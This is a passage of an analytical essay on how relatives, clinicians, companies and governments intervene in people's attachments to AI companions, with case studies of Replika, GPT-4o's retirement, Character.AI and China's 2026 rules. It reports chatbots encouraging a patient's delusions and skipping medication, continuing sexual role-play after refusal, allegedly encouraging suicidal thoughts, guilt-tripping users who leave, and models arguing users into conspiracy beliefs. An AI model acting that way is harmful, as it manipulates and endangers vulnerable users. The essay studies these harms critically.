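The week's notice stops him from cancelling on a bad night. The clinician protects him if he really has changed his mind, and the lock ends in two weeks even if nobody helps him. Mill's objection to selling oneself into slavery would apply to an instruction he could never get out of. Outside psychiatric law, a court might well refuse to enforce even this version against a competent adult, so the arrangement would depend on the rescuer handing over his card and passwords in advance.

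The widower is a poor candidate for binding. Suppose that when he installed the app, he gave his daughter the password and asked her never to let him on for more than an hour a day. Two years later he enjoys his long evenings on the app and wants to withdraw the request. He has no illness to recover from, so there is no reason to treat his first opinion as the real one. He has changed his mind, so she should give him back the password.

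### Talking someone round

The main difference between exit counselling and deprogramming is that the person can leave, and this changes the rest of the method. An exit counsellor usually starts by discussing with the family what the group teaches, what the member gets from it, and whether the relatives have misjudged it. If they go ahead, the family asks the member to talk with the counsellor for two or three days, often alongside a former member of the group. The counsellor offers information that the group may have withheld, such as court records, and the member can check it. If the counsellor bores or insults the member, the member will soon leave.

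Some families have held these meetings without warning because they feared the group would forbid the meetings. The rescuer's brother doesn't have that excuse, because no group will hide the rescuer from him, so he can say in advance who is coming and why.

He may not need a professional. In the Open University's *How to get someone out of a cult*, the religious studies scholar Suzanne Newcombe advises relatives to stay in touch, avoid shaming the person and ask about specific things. She warns against the words "cult" and "brainwashed", because members have often heard that outsiders won't understand, and such labels seem to confirm it. The term "AI psychosis" would probably have the same effect on the rescuer. She suggests asking how much money would be reasonable to spend, and whether it might be wise to protect some savings in case things change. The brother could ask both questions now,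 and the rescuer could answer them without giving up his belief. Asking the second might save the rest of the rescuer's money.

Some interventions end with an ultimatum that the member choose between the relatives and the group. This can be honest. If the brother says he will no longer lend the rescuer money, he is only declining to pay for computers, and if he says he cannot listen to another word about the captive mind, he is only deciding how to spend his own evening. It becomes pressure when he threatens to take away something the rescuer can't do without, or invents a penalty unrelated to the harm. Suppose the brother owns the flat where the rescuer lives and threatens to evict him unless he deletes his account. The rescuer can refuse only by becoming homeless. If he gives in, his brother will learn no more about his beliefs than Eilers's captors learned about Eilers's when he pretended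 to agree with them. The rescuer might also choose the chatbot, and then have nobody else to talk to.

### Training the relatives

There seem to be no controlled trials of exit counselling. The best-tested similar method is Community Reinforcement and Family Training (CRAFT), which teaches the families of people who drink or take drugs and refuse treatment. For example, a wife learns what usually comes before her husband's drinking, makes sober evenings pleasant, and withdraws her company when he drinks. She stops protecting him from the consequences, so she no longer phones his boss with an excuse. She also learns to keep herself safe, enjoy her own life, and suggest treatment when he might want it.

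Miller, Meyers and Tonigan (1999), in *Engaging the Unmotivated in Treatment for Alcohol Problems*, randomly assigned 130 relatives and friends of problem drinkers to one of three programmes. After CRAFT, 64% of the drinkers entered treatment, compared with 30% when counsellors prepared the family for a surprise confrontation and 13% when they encouraged relatives to attend Al-Anon, a fellowship that teaches them to stop trying to control the drinker. Most families assigned to the confrontation never went through with it, which explains much of its lower rate.

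Meyers developed CRAFT himself, so independent results matter. In a German trial by Bischof and colleagues (2016), about 40% of drinkers whose relatives received CRAFT entered treatment within three months, compared with 14% of those whose relatives were on a waiting list. A self-help workbook for gamblers' families had weaker results. Hodgins and colleagues (2007) found that gamblers whose families received it gambled on fewer days, but the harm from their gambling did not differ significantly between the groups.

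Nobody appears to have tested CRAFT for AI relationships. The rescuer's brother might apply it by inviting him climbing on Saturdays, leaving without a row when the conversation turns to the mission, and mentioning a doctor when the rescuer complains that he can't sleep. This is a sort of manipulation, since the brother would be rewarding only some behaviour. But he could explain exactly what he was doing without spoiling it, because a good morning's climbing is a real reason to leave the house. By Colburn's test, this is far less covert than the hidden advertisement for ice cream.

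CRAFT also makes sense only if there is a problem worth treating. If the widower's daughter used it on him, she would be training him out of something that does him no evident harm.

Relatives can also turn to one another. Étienne Brisson, a Canadian, started the Human Line Project in 2025 after someone in his family became delusional while using ChatGPT. It collects people's accounts and runs online support groups for former users and for families. *The Agony of Opacity* (2025) suggests it as a model for a formal reporting centre, whose staff would investigate what a chatbot did and explain it to the person affected. A former user can say "I believed that too", which a relative usually can't. But people who join such a group already blame a chatbot, so they may assume the same explanation for every new case. A group for frightened relatives would also be wise to decide early never to refer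 families to anyone who uses force, since the Cult Awareness Network went bankrupt over a volunteer's referral to someone who did.

### A relative who may ask but not decide

In Singapore, a spouse, parent, child or sibling can ask the National Council on Problem Gambling to bar someone from the country's casinos, but a committee of assessors decides the case. The committee can make a provisional order, and the gambler has a chance to be heard before it becomes final. The committee has to find that the gambling caused the family serious harm. The gambler can later ask it to change or cancel the order.

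The gambler can't refuse such an order, so it is more forceful than anything else in this section. It is still a good model in some respects, because the family has to show harm to itself without having to prove what the gambler is thinking, and the order bars the gambler from only one kind of building.

The rule would transfer badly to AI companions. Casino staff can check identity cards, but nobody can do that for every chatbot. A ban would also cut someone off from conversation and information, which matter more to freedom of thought than gambling does. The widower's daughter would lose her case, because humiliation does not count as serious harm. Even the rescuer's brother might lose, since the rescuer is spending his own savings and may have no dependants. The rule would fit the case of a parent who had spent the rent money on a companion.

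### The parents' wider powers

The parents of the 15-year-old don't need a committee's approval to limit her hours, remove the app or take the phone, and ordinarily nobody will ask them for evidence.

Parents' authority over a child shrinks as she grows up. In *Gillick* (1985), a case about contraceptive advice to girls under 16, Britain's House of Lords held that a parent's right to decide yields once a child has enough understanding to decide for herself. The ruling concerned medical treatment, but its reasoning suggests that parents should treat a 15-year-old differently from an eight-year-old, and at least hear the older child out before intervening.

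She may want to stop too, and if so, she needs help with a plan more than punishment. A sudden ban could also go badly. In a post that Namvarpour and colleagues quote, a user reported having a panic attack on waking up to find the site down. The parents could agree with her on a date to stop, cut her hours gradually, and arrange something else for the evenings.

Her parents would have good reason to move faster if the companion were harming her directly. Namvarpour and colleagues describe a chatbot that continued sexual role-play after the user had explicitly refused. If her companion did this, her parents should stop it the same day. They can do so without reading two years of her private conversations, which would lose them much of her trust and help them little in deciding whether to act.

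### What clinicians now advise

More than three-quarters of psychologists in an American Psychological Association survey had patients who discussed using AI for their mental health, according to epocrates' *APA issues guide on safer patient AI use in mental health* (2026). Among psychologists whose patients used chatbots socially or as a mental health aid, 68% said these patients felt supported or validated, 36% reported dependency and 15% reported distorted thinking or delusions. Only 6.3% of invited psychologists took part, and those with a worrying case may have been more likely to reply.

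The usual advice to clinicians is to ask every patient about their AI use. Shaddy Saba of New York University, interviewed for Michigan Public's *'How are you using AI?' Your therapist should ask you that question* (2026), compares this to asking about alcohol, where the question implies no judgement. The psychiatrist Torous, in *How to Talk to Patients About Their AI Use*, reports that his team gave more than 100 clinicians a story about a man who talks to a chatbot for hours each night and has dropped a support group that was helping him. Most responded with curiosity, but many did not ask how much or when he used the chatbot. Torous would also ask what the man gets from the chatbot, what it is replacing, and whether he would share a transcript.

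*The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI* (Hudon, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) groups similar questions under AI use, reasons, attachment, reality and risk, and effect on functioning. Attachment has its own heading because it can matter to a patient who has no delusion and is coping well. Hudon and colleagues also warn clinicians not to assume that preferring an AI is a sign of illness. Their framework is a teaching aid that nobody has yet validated, but a clinician who followed it would probably leave the widower alone.

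Patients may admit to using a chatbot without revealing what they told it, as *The Parallel Consultation* points out, and a delusion may be in the part they leave out. Wallace, in *Every Mental Health Practice Needs a Position on Clients’ Use of AI*, thinks clinicians can ask about AI use without treating every conversation as something they may inspect. Reading a few excerpts together, as Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, is a sensible compromise between relying on the patient's account and asking to see everything.

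Clinicians with little time should prioritize patients in their first episode of psychosis. Researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center searched the records of 215,712 mental health patients. They found that AI-associated psychosis was rare overall but most common in this group, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026).

For treatment, Olisaeloka and colleagues recommend limits on chatbot use, better sleep, less alcohol and drug use, and more human company. The limits on chatbot use have a theoretical basis. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) compares user and chatbot to two people who share a delusion and keep strengthening it in each other. In 300 simulated conversations, one copy of a model played a user, whose level of paranoia varied, and another played the chatbot. Paranoia on each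 side raised it on the other. If people behave this way, a break would interrupt the loop. But no people took part, so the simulation mainly shows how the chatbot's side of the loop works.

Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026) give the most detailed account of treatment in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*. A 19-year-old man believed that coded messages online were guiding him on a mission. Six weeks of antipsychotic tablets had helped little. A peer-support worker who had won his trust learned that he spent hours a day with a chatbot he called Noah, which agreed with him that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip doses.

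The team told the patient they were worried about how advice from Noah, the chatbot, was affecting his health, but did not argue about whether Noah was right. They spent four weekly sessions explaining how chatbots work and why they tend to agree with people. With his consent, they replaced his tablets with a monthly injection. He also helped write a safety plan, under which he would delete the chat history, switch off the memory, use the chatbot only for short supervised tasks and join a group for people with social anxiety. Over about three months his delusions weakened, and he became disappointed with Noah for misleading him.

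This case involves one patient, and so much changed at once that nobody can tell what worked. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas noticed that his stability closely followed the injections. Deleting the chat history also destroyed the best record of what the chatbot had written, so it would be better to save a copy first. But the order of the team's steps is a good example for others. They gained his trust, found out about the chatbot, named a specific harm and then agreed a plan with him. If he had refused, they would have needed the grounds for involuntary commitment to go further.

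Clinical expertise carries less weight when there is no illness. *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) reports that some clinicians treat heavy chatbot users as if they had an addiction. That may suit a patient who wants to stop and can't. But a therapist who tried to cure the widower of loving the wrong kind of partner would be doing something closer to conversion therapy. Grohol (2026) says in *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner* that patients like him deserve responses that are "neither dismissive nor uncritically validating".

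### Using AI to correct what AI has done

Chatbots can also talk people out of false beliefs. For *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each described the theory and the evidence for it in their own words, then spent about eight minutes exchanging three rounds of messages with GPT-4 Turbo, which was instructed to change their mind. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, but barely changed among people who discussed an unrelated subject. About a quarter of the believers no longer leaned towards the theory. The effect was just as large ten days and two months later.

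Follow-up experiments suggest that the conversations worked mainly because of the facts the model presented. They had little effect when the researchers barred the model from using facts and evidence. They worked about as well when participants thought they were talking to a human expert, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on special trust in machines.

The same ability can also promote conspiracy theories. In further experiments, Costello and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o argue for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about. It was about as good at increasing belief as at reducing it, and participants rated the version that promoted the theory more favourably. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories, and a second conversation could reverse the increase in belief.

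These participants were not psychiatric patients. A delusion often resists the kind of evidence that moved them, and nobody has shown that such conversations help people with psychosis. At least one case is encouraging. Olisaeloka and colleagues describe a man with no psychiatric history who became convinced, during three weeks with ChatGPT, that he had invented a groundbreaking mathematical formula. According to *The New York Times*, he began to let go of the belief when he described the formula to another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which replied that it was almost certainly not real.

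Using a second chatbot to correct a belief that the first encouraged is much easier to defend if it gives the rescuer facts he can check for himself. People accept books that correct errors in other books. But if he drops his belief merely because a second fluent chatbot contradicts the first, he is still letting chatbots decide what he thinks, and a third could persuade him again.

Openness matters because it lets him guard against the influence. *The Agony of Opacity* warns that users might feel manipulated if they saw a chatbot's working notes include "my next step is to persuade the user to shift their beliefs". They would have reason to feel that way if nobody had told them the chatbot was trying to persuade them. People also resent unexplained limits. The same paper cites studies in which users felt rejected when a chatbot's safety features activated, and then looked for ways around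 them.

Consent matters as well as openness, since a man can know that he is being persuaded without having agreed to it. It also matters which chatbot does the persuading. If the brother got into the rescuer's account and secretly rewrote the persona to make the companion express doubts, the brother would be exploiting the rescuer's trust in it. The same doubts would be unobjectionable if the rescuer had asked for them in a safety plan while he was well.

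The brother could try this honestly by asking the rescuer to put his best evidence to a different chatbot, in his own words and with its memory switched off, and by admitting that he hopes the answer will change the rescuer's mind. They could then check the chatbot's claims together. The rescuer may refuse, or he may agree and remain just as convinced.

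## Companies and governments that change or remove a companion

The rescuer can refuse to put his evidence to a second chatbot, but he would have no say if the provider withdrew the one he already has. Since 2023, providers have changed or removed companions for very large numbers of people at once, sometimes because a government had acted. They didn't check whether any particular user was deluded, dependent or harmed, so people who were becoming ill lost their companions at the same time as people who were simply enjoying them.

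### Replika's erotic role-play, 2023

Luka, the company behind Replika, used to let paying users exchange erotic messages with their companions. In early February 2023 it removed this feature without notice, and companions began changing the subject when users sent such messages. Luka's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, said the company had never intended the app for erotic use. Around the same time, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people.

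Many users experienced this as a change in a partner. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) cites a Harvard study in which about 37% of Replika users described their companion as a partner. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) describes a case study by Ciriello and others in which users treated the change as equivalent to the companion's death and felt that the company had betrayed them.

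In late March, Luka let users who had joined before 1 February return to the older version. A sign-up date has nothing to do with whether erotic messages were harming someone. If the worry was about children, checking users' ages would have addressed it without changing adults' companions.

### GPT-4o, August 2025 to February 2026

GPT-4o became ChatGPT's default model in May 2024. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5, presenting the change as an upgrade, and removed GPT-4o for most users. Thousands protested within hours under the hashtag #Keep4o. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users.

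Lai studied 1,482 English-language posts that 381 accounts made under the hashtag in nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% said the writer depended on it for work or other practical tasks. Some people thought their companion could not survive on another model, including one who wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

Among posts that mentioned losing a choice, 27.7% also made claims about users' rights, compared with 14.9% of the others. The share was 51.6% among posts with words such as "forced", but there were only 31 of those. Expressions of grief showed no clear link to rights claims. Lai reports these figures as associations, and complaining that a company took away your choice is already close to claiming a right to choose. Still, some users seem to have objected to how OpenAI acted as well as to what they lost. One of them wrote, "I want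 to be able to pick who I talk to."

Users who selected the restored GPT-4o did not always get replies from it. In September 2025, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system might switch to a different model when a conversation became emotional, whichever one the user had selected. This may have protected some people, but it also meant that a woman confiding in GPT-4o about her divorce could receive the next reply from a model she had deliberately avoided.

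On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had restored the model because some subscribers needed more time and preferred its warmth. It said that newer models now had better personalities and adjustable warmth, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. ChatGPT has so many users that 0.1% is still a lot of people, and most users could not choose GPT-4o because they had no subscription. This time OpenAI did not bring the model back.

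The announcement did not mention emotional reliance, but *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that in August 2025 OpenAI had listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements. If concern about attachment contributed to the retirement, users should have been able to read and dispute that reason, since they could hardly argue with a usage figure.

Keeman and Keeman provide some evidence that there was a safety case for replacing GPT-4o. They ran 14 scripted emotional conversations, five times each, on GPT-4o and two newer OpenAI models, and an automated system rated the replies out of 10. Average empathy scores barely differed, ranging from 8.73 to 8.83. Crisis recognition improved from 8.41 for GPT-4o to 9.20 for GPT-5-mini, the newest model, but the safety of the advice fell from 9.70 to 9.28. In a script about a child who self-harms, GPT-4o scored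 only 3.6 for recognising the crisis in the early messages, while GPT-5-mini never scored below 7.8.

So the newer models may well have protected some users better. But the scripts were short, no real users took part, and GPT-5-mini was not the model OpenAI said most people had moved to. An equal empathy score also doesn't make up for the loss to the person who missed Rui, any more than an equally kind stranger would replace a friend.

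Wu's much larger study, from August 2026, covers 61,846 posts in 38 languages, made by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Users made a specific demand in 27,560 of these posts. In 46% of those, they wanted OpenAI to explain its decisions, respond to users or accept responsibility, and in 42% they wanted to keep or regain GPT-4o. In about 20%, they asked for more control over which model they used, and in 12% for a fairer transition, for instance with longer notice. They asked for compensation or another specific remedy in only 1%.

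Wu used an AI model, GPT-4o mini, to sort the posts and has not finished checking its reliability. The checks so far cover the reasons people gave but not their demands, so the four-point gap between accountability and access may mean little. Both studies also describe people who cared enough to protest (accounts in Wu's averaged almost ten posts), so they can't show what most GPT-4o users wanted.

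### Character.AI, October 2025 to December 2026

Character.AI announced on 29 October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November. It cited regulators' questions and news reports about how such chats might affect teenagers. Families had also sued it over the deaths of children. The company first limited these users to two hours of chat a day, and after ending the chats it still let them make videos and stories with characters. It did not restore the chats, although users expressed distress on forums.

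Character.AI gave its users four weeks and gradually reduced their chat time, which was better than anything Replika's users got, but it still used age as the only test for who lost access. If the 15-year-old had been talking to a companion because her classmates bullied her, her parents could not have asked for another month while they dealt with the school.

Adults kept their companions, but the company was running out of money and filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. 爱范儿's *当一家 AI 陪伴公司死去* (2026) reports that it had about 12 million monthly users and was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. Disney was ready to pay $20 million to license some of the company's intellectual property. If no buyer appeared, users would be able to export their data, but nobody promised that their characters would continue on another service.

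Character.AI users' conversations were among the assets for sale, and 42 state attorneys general moved to block their sale (TechSpot, November 2026, *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*). In early December, a buyer won the platform with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. Character.AI said that the service would keep running and that user data would move with it, except for the accounts and data of under-18s (Character.AI, December 2026, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*).

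The bankruptcy could have ended millions of relationships, though it was not an intervention, since nobody was trying to change an attachment. A judge oversaw the process, but bankruptcy courts deal mainly with a company's debts and have no obvious reason to consider its users' attachments.

### China's rules, July 2026

On 10 April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies issued rules for AI services that imitate a human personality and keep up an emotional interaction. The rules took effect on 15 July. They exempt services such as customer support and work assistants, provided that these don't involve continuing emotional interaction. The full text, in a Japanese translation in シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), includes these duties:

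- Dependence (Articles 8 and 10): providers may not pander to users so much that they induce dependence or addiction and damage real relationships. They may not manipulate users into unreasonable decisions, or make replacing human company a goal of the service.
- Emergency contacts (Articles 12 and 13): providers must collect a user's age and the details of a guardian or emergency contact. They must help, and promptly tell that contact, if they discover that a user's life or health is in danger or that the user is suffering a major financial loss.
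- Minors (Article 14): providers may not offer virtual partners or relatives to anyone under 18. Children under 14 need a parent's consent for any other companion service.
- Leaving (Articles 19 and 20): the service must stop promptly when the user asks, and may not keep the conversation going to prevent it. A provider that closes a service must tell users in advance or, if it can't, publish a notice promptly.

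The clause on financial loss would cover the rescuer. A Chinese provider that noticed his spending would have to contact the person he had named, perhaps his brother. His brother might welcome the call, but the rules do not specify how sure the provider must be or require a person to check the evidence first. A novelist writing about a ruined gambler could set off the same alert.

An earlier draft required a human to take over the conversation when a user clearly raised self-harm, according to Singer and Sheehan (2026) in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*. They also report the scholar Jeremy Daum's objection that a stranger suddenly appearing in a private conversation could make things worse. The final text leaves this requirement out.

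Adults may still have AI partners under these rules. The provider must make clear that they are talking to software, remind them of the time after every two hours of continuous use, show a prominent warning if they seem dependent, and step in during a crisis. The widower could accept these requirements, though the reminders and warnings might irritate him.

Many Chinese adults lost their companions. Tencent removed user-made characters from its assistant Yuanbao on 30 June. ByteDance's Doubao, with about 345 million monthly users, and Alibaba's Qwen, with about 166 million, followed in July. *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that ByteDance told Doubao users on 3 July that their characters would stop on 15 July. Alibaba told Qwen users on 4 July and switched off humanlike characters six days later. None of these companies has published how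 many people kept a companion.

A general chatbot would have been hard to run under the new rules. According to 虎嗅网's *字节阿里旗下豆包千问下架智能体 用户虚拟伴侣面临断连* (2026), users can turn even a character designed for work into an emotional companion, and no company can easily supervise millions of characters. ByteDance sent its users to Maoxiang, a separate companion app where adults can build new ones. Money also mattered. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of another technology company, says in The Star's *Beijing edict leaves Chinese with virtual lovers heartbroken* that companions brought high risk and low returns.

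This left users with nobody to hold responsible, because the government could say it had not banned companions for adults and the companies could say they were complying with the government. Ma and Zhang (2026) report in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* that Doubao, in its notice, attributed the closure to a "product adjustment" rather than to compliance.

Doubao kept old conversations readable until 15 October. Article 16 of the Chinese rules requires providers to let users copy and delete their chat histories, although The Next Web's *Doubao's AI companions are gone* says the rules give users no right to take their data with them. Qwen's characters closed five days before Article 16 took effect, and Qwen had told users that they would lose their earlier conversations at that point.

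### What users lost, and why the state acted

Yan Yongqi, a 19-year-old student who had exchanged 280,000 messages with an AI boyfriend on Doubao, told Bloomberg, whose report The Star republished, that she had cried every day and felt she could not go on living. Li Linlin, 24, never got to say goodbye to her AI boyfriend. *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (Fu, 2026) quotes her comparing the loss to being "forced to be separated by our parents".

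One woman's account supports both sides. In Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners*, a user surnamed Chen says that she modelled a character on her former boyfriend, and that chatting with it became an addiction and made her cling to the past. Officials had someone like her in mind. But she was still attached to the character after Doubao closed it. She joined a protest group, paid another service to recreate it, and said she would gladly pay to have the original back. By contrast, Lumi Yu, 21, told Bloomberg that she would take up hobbies and avoid such relationships in future because losing one hurt too much.

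These women chose to talk to journalists, and people who barely noticed the change had little reason to. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* also mentions parents who were relieved.

The state acted mainly to prevent dependence. Xinhua (2026), the official news agency, cited a survey of more than 8,500 minors in which over 20% said they only wanted to chat with AI, not real people. The head of a state research institute, quoted in The Star, warned of addiction, social withdrawal and a loss of empathy. These are reasonable fears about children, but a survey of minors is poor evidence about a 24-year-old, and it can't show that chatbots caused the children's preference.

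Some users suspected another motive. Song Wenxin, a designer in Chengdu, told Fu that the government wanted women to have more children and would ban any app that distracted them. The rules don't mention birth rates, and Song offered no proof, but an explanation as vague as "product adjustment" gives people little reason to drop that suspicion.

The Chinese legal scholars 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the rules for relying on a single standard of vulnerability and propose also considering a person's mental state. This would spare many healthy adults from intervention, but providers would have to judge the mental state of everyone who talks to a companion, and automated detectors are likely to flag many healthy people by mistake.

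### American laws, alerts and lawsuits

American states have mostly left adults' companions alone. 辛 (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, compares China's draft rules with the laws of New York and California. 辛 finds that the American laws let adults decide how close to get to a chatbot and intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide, while the Chinese draft treats users as vulnerable and their relationships with other people as something for the state to protect.

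New York's companion law took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both impose the usual duties on disclosure and talk of suicide. Laws in Oregon and Washington take effect on 1 January 2027. They also restrict certain manipulative tactics with minors, such as messages in which a companion acts as though the user has abandoned it. Just Security found no American statute that, like China's, bans providers from inducing dependence in adults. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies to explain how they check their companions' safety. Almost a year later, the commission had not produced a rule, a settlement or an enforcement action.

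None of these states required providers to take an adult's companion away, so the laws are weak where the companion itself is the problem. Reminding the widower that his companion is software tells him nothing new, and the rescuer would probably think the captors had forced the companion to say it.

Alerts to other people depend more on the provider. For teenagers, OpenAI's system and trained reviewers may notify linked parents in cases of acute distress, and in rare cases the police. For adults, OpenAI offers an optional trusted contact, but this covers only signs of self-harm. China requires users to name an emergency contact before they can use a companion, and adds financial loss to the reasons for calling that contact. Adults who name someone under that rule have consented only in a limited sense, since they would otherwise have no companion. The voluntary version is more respectful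 of users, but it will miss people like the rescuer, who sees no danger and so has no reason to name anyone.

Lawsuits are the only American method that examines what happened to a particular person. California's statute lets people sue providers that break it, and families have also sued under general law. A Florida mother whose son killed himself alleged that a Character.AI companion had encouraged his suicidal thoughts, and the case ended in a settlement. The family of Adam Raine, a California teenager who killed himself, sued OpenAI. Another suit alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the delusions of a Connecticut man who killed his mother and himself.

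Suing the provider, like the fraud claim in *Molko*, confines nobody and doesn't require a court to rule on what a user may believe. But a lawsuit usually comes after the worst harm has happened. If it settles, whether the chatbot caused the death remains unresolved, and other providers learn what a case may cost them but not what, if anything, the company did wrong. If Character.AI went bankrupt, even a family with a strong claim might have to wait alongside its other creditors, because American law normally halts lawsuits against a bankrupt company.

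### Does a provider owe anyone a persona?

On one view, a provider that thinks a companion is harming people may stop selling it, just as a carmaker recalls every car with faulty brakes without waiting to learn which drivers will crash. Assessing users one by one would mean reading their private conversations and guessing at diagnoses. A general change avoids that and spares people the insult of being told that they in particular are unwell.

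Users also can't expect a persona to last forever, because old models cost money to run and someone has to keep them safe. Users' attachment doesn't oblige a company to keep a persona running, just as listeners' love of a radio serial doesn't oblige the actors to keep performing it, however long they have listened.

The comparison with brakes leaves out how the users became attached. The provider gives the companion a memory and an affectionate manner, may have it message users who stay away, and earns money from users who keep coming back. Because the provider encouraged this reliance, it can't fairly blame users for it once the reliance becomes expensive to support. A therapist may retire, but a decent one warns her patients and helps them find someone else. If she closed her practice without warning, she would wrong them even if the therapy had been doing them no good.

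When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, it could say in its defense that it had sold a general chatbot and had not asked anyone to fall in love with it. It no longer had that defense when it announced the model's retirement the following January, because thousands of people had by then told the company what GPT-4o meant to them. OpenAI did give notice the second time, and it built some of what users had missed into newer models.

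The provider's argument therefore justifies ending a companion. Users have no right to keep the persona, but the provider owes them notice, an honest explanation and some way to object.

### Notice, explanation and appeal

Giving every user a hearing before changing or removing a companion would go beyond what American courts require even of governments when a decision applies to everyone alike. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Denver's property owners had no constitutional right to a hearing before the state raised all their valuations by 40%. The Court reasoned that when a rule affects more than a few people, they can't all have a direct say. Owners do have a right to be heard when officials decide something about them individually.

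The constitutional rule doesn't bind private companies, but the distinction is useful. OpenAI could not have held a hearing for each GPT-4o user, and there would have been little to decide at one, because the retirement did not depend on facts about any individual user. If a provider closes the rescuer's account because a detector has flagged him as delusional, it has made a judgement about him. The provider should tell him what that judgement was and let him respond to a person who can reverse it.

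Fair notice depends on the danger. If a companion threatens suicide when users try to leave, its provider should stop those messages the same day, which seldom requires removing the whole character. When a provider removes a companion because of cost or low use, it has no reason to rush, and three months' notice would be a reasonable minimum. In that time users could save what they want to keep, arrange other company and say goodbye. Qwen's six days' notice was far too short. The agencies had published the rules three months before the rules took effect, so the companies could have warned people much sooner.

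An honest explanation gives the real reason and the evidence for it. Users can then offer to pay more if the problem is money, or challenge the research if it is harm. OpenAI's account of GPT-4o's retirement was far better than an explanation like "product adjustment", because it at least gave a figure that others could question. A provider should also disclose changes to a companion that is still running, because secretly making it colder to weaken users' attachments is harder to defend than openly shutting it down.

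An appeal could give a user more time with a model, though it can't require the provider to run the model indefinitely for one person. For example, a psychiatrist might write that a patient is halfway through reducing her use and that a sudden end would be dangerous. Appeals matter most when a general rule depends on a fact about the user. An adult whom software has classified as 16 should be able to correct the mistake within days. China's rules require a way to contest that classification and a complaints procedure with stated deadlines. Neither would have helped Yan, because her provider had not made a mistake about her age or anything else about her.

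Governments should meet a higher standard than companies because a national ban can close every lawful service at once, while users who lose one provider's companion may find something similar elsewhere. Before passing a ban, a legislature should show that a milder rule, such as a ban on guilt-inducing messages, would not be enough. It should also consider how companies are likely to comply. If the cheapest way to obey a rule about pop-ups is to delete millions of companions, officials can foresee that and allow time for a separate adult service to open first.

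If the widower's app closed under these standards, the company would tell him three months ahead and give the true reason. He could ask for more time if he were ill or newly bereaved, but he could not insist that the company keep his partner running for the rest of his life. His daughter might be relieved, but Sunday lunch would not fill the six evenings a week he would then have empty.

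## Reversibility: what can be undone

If the widower's provider kept his partner's files when it closed the app, it could start the companion again a year later. If it deleted them, it could only offer him a stranger with the same name. Reversibility is how far the effects of an intervention, or of leaving things alone, can later be undone. Anyone who might be wrong about a user should consider it separately for four things:

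- Access to the companion: a provider can unlock an account in a minute, but without a copy it can't restore memories it has deleted.
- The belief: someone who gives up a belief can return to it, while someone who resists pressure may end up holding it more firmly than before.
- Ties with other people: a brother can apologise for reading private conversations, but he can't forget what he read.
- Legal or social standing: a judge can end a conservatorship, but neighbours who watched the police take a man to hospital will remember it.

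Doing nothing can be as irreversible as intervening. Nobody can undo a suicide, and a diabetic who stops taking insulin may suffer permanent damage within days. The rescuer could recover some of his lost savings by reselling his computers, though for much less than he paid. Waiting for certainty is therefore not always the cautious choice, though it usually is for the widower's daughter, who can still speak up next month.

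### What forced deprogramming achieved

Deprogramming is the best-documented attempt to change adults' beliefs by force outside prisons and hospitals. Deprogrammers put their success rate at 75% to 85%, but researchers found lower rates. In 1982 the psychologist Michael Langone printed a questionnaire in a newsletter for people worried about cults, and 94 parents replied. Sixty-two of their children had undergone forced deprogramming, which lasted eight and a half days on average. Of these, 39 (63%) left their groups and 23 went back, six of whom later left on their own.

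The sociologist David Bromley used news reports and internal documents to trace almost 400 attempts to deprogram members of the Unification Church. About 60% of those members left the church. But according to Anson Shupe's encyclopedia entry *Deprogramming* (2005), most of the successes involved people who had only just joined or had already begun to drift away.

A success rate of about 60% means little unless we know how many members would have left anyway. The sociologist James Beckford found that about three-quarters of the Unification Church's British recruits left within a year of joining, which fits Barker's results from the London workshops. The psychiatrist Saul Levine, who studied more than 400 members of 15 groups, also found that leaving was common. According to *Brainwashed! Scholars of Cults Accuse Each Other of Bad Faith*, Bromley says that recruits typically leave such groups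 after a few months and that hardly any stay longer than two years.

Take 100 members like those in Langone's survey. Deprogramming gets 63 of them out at once, and about ten more leave later, which makes 73. What the force added depends on how many would have left without it:

| Would have left unaided | Extra departures per 100 abductions | Abductions per extra departure |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 48 | about 2 |
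| 50 | 23 | about 4 |
| 75 | none | – |

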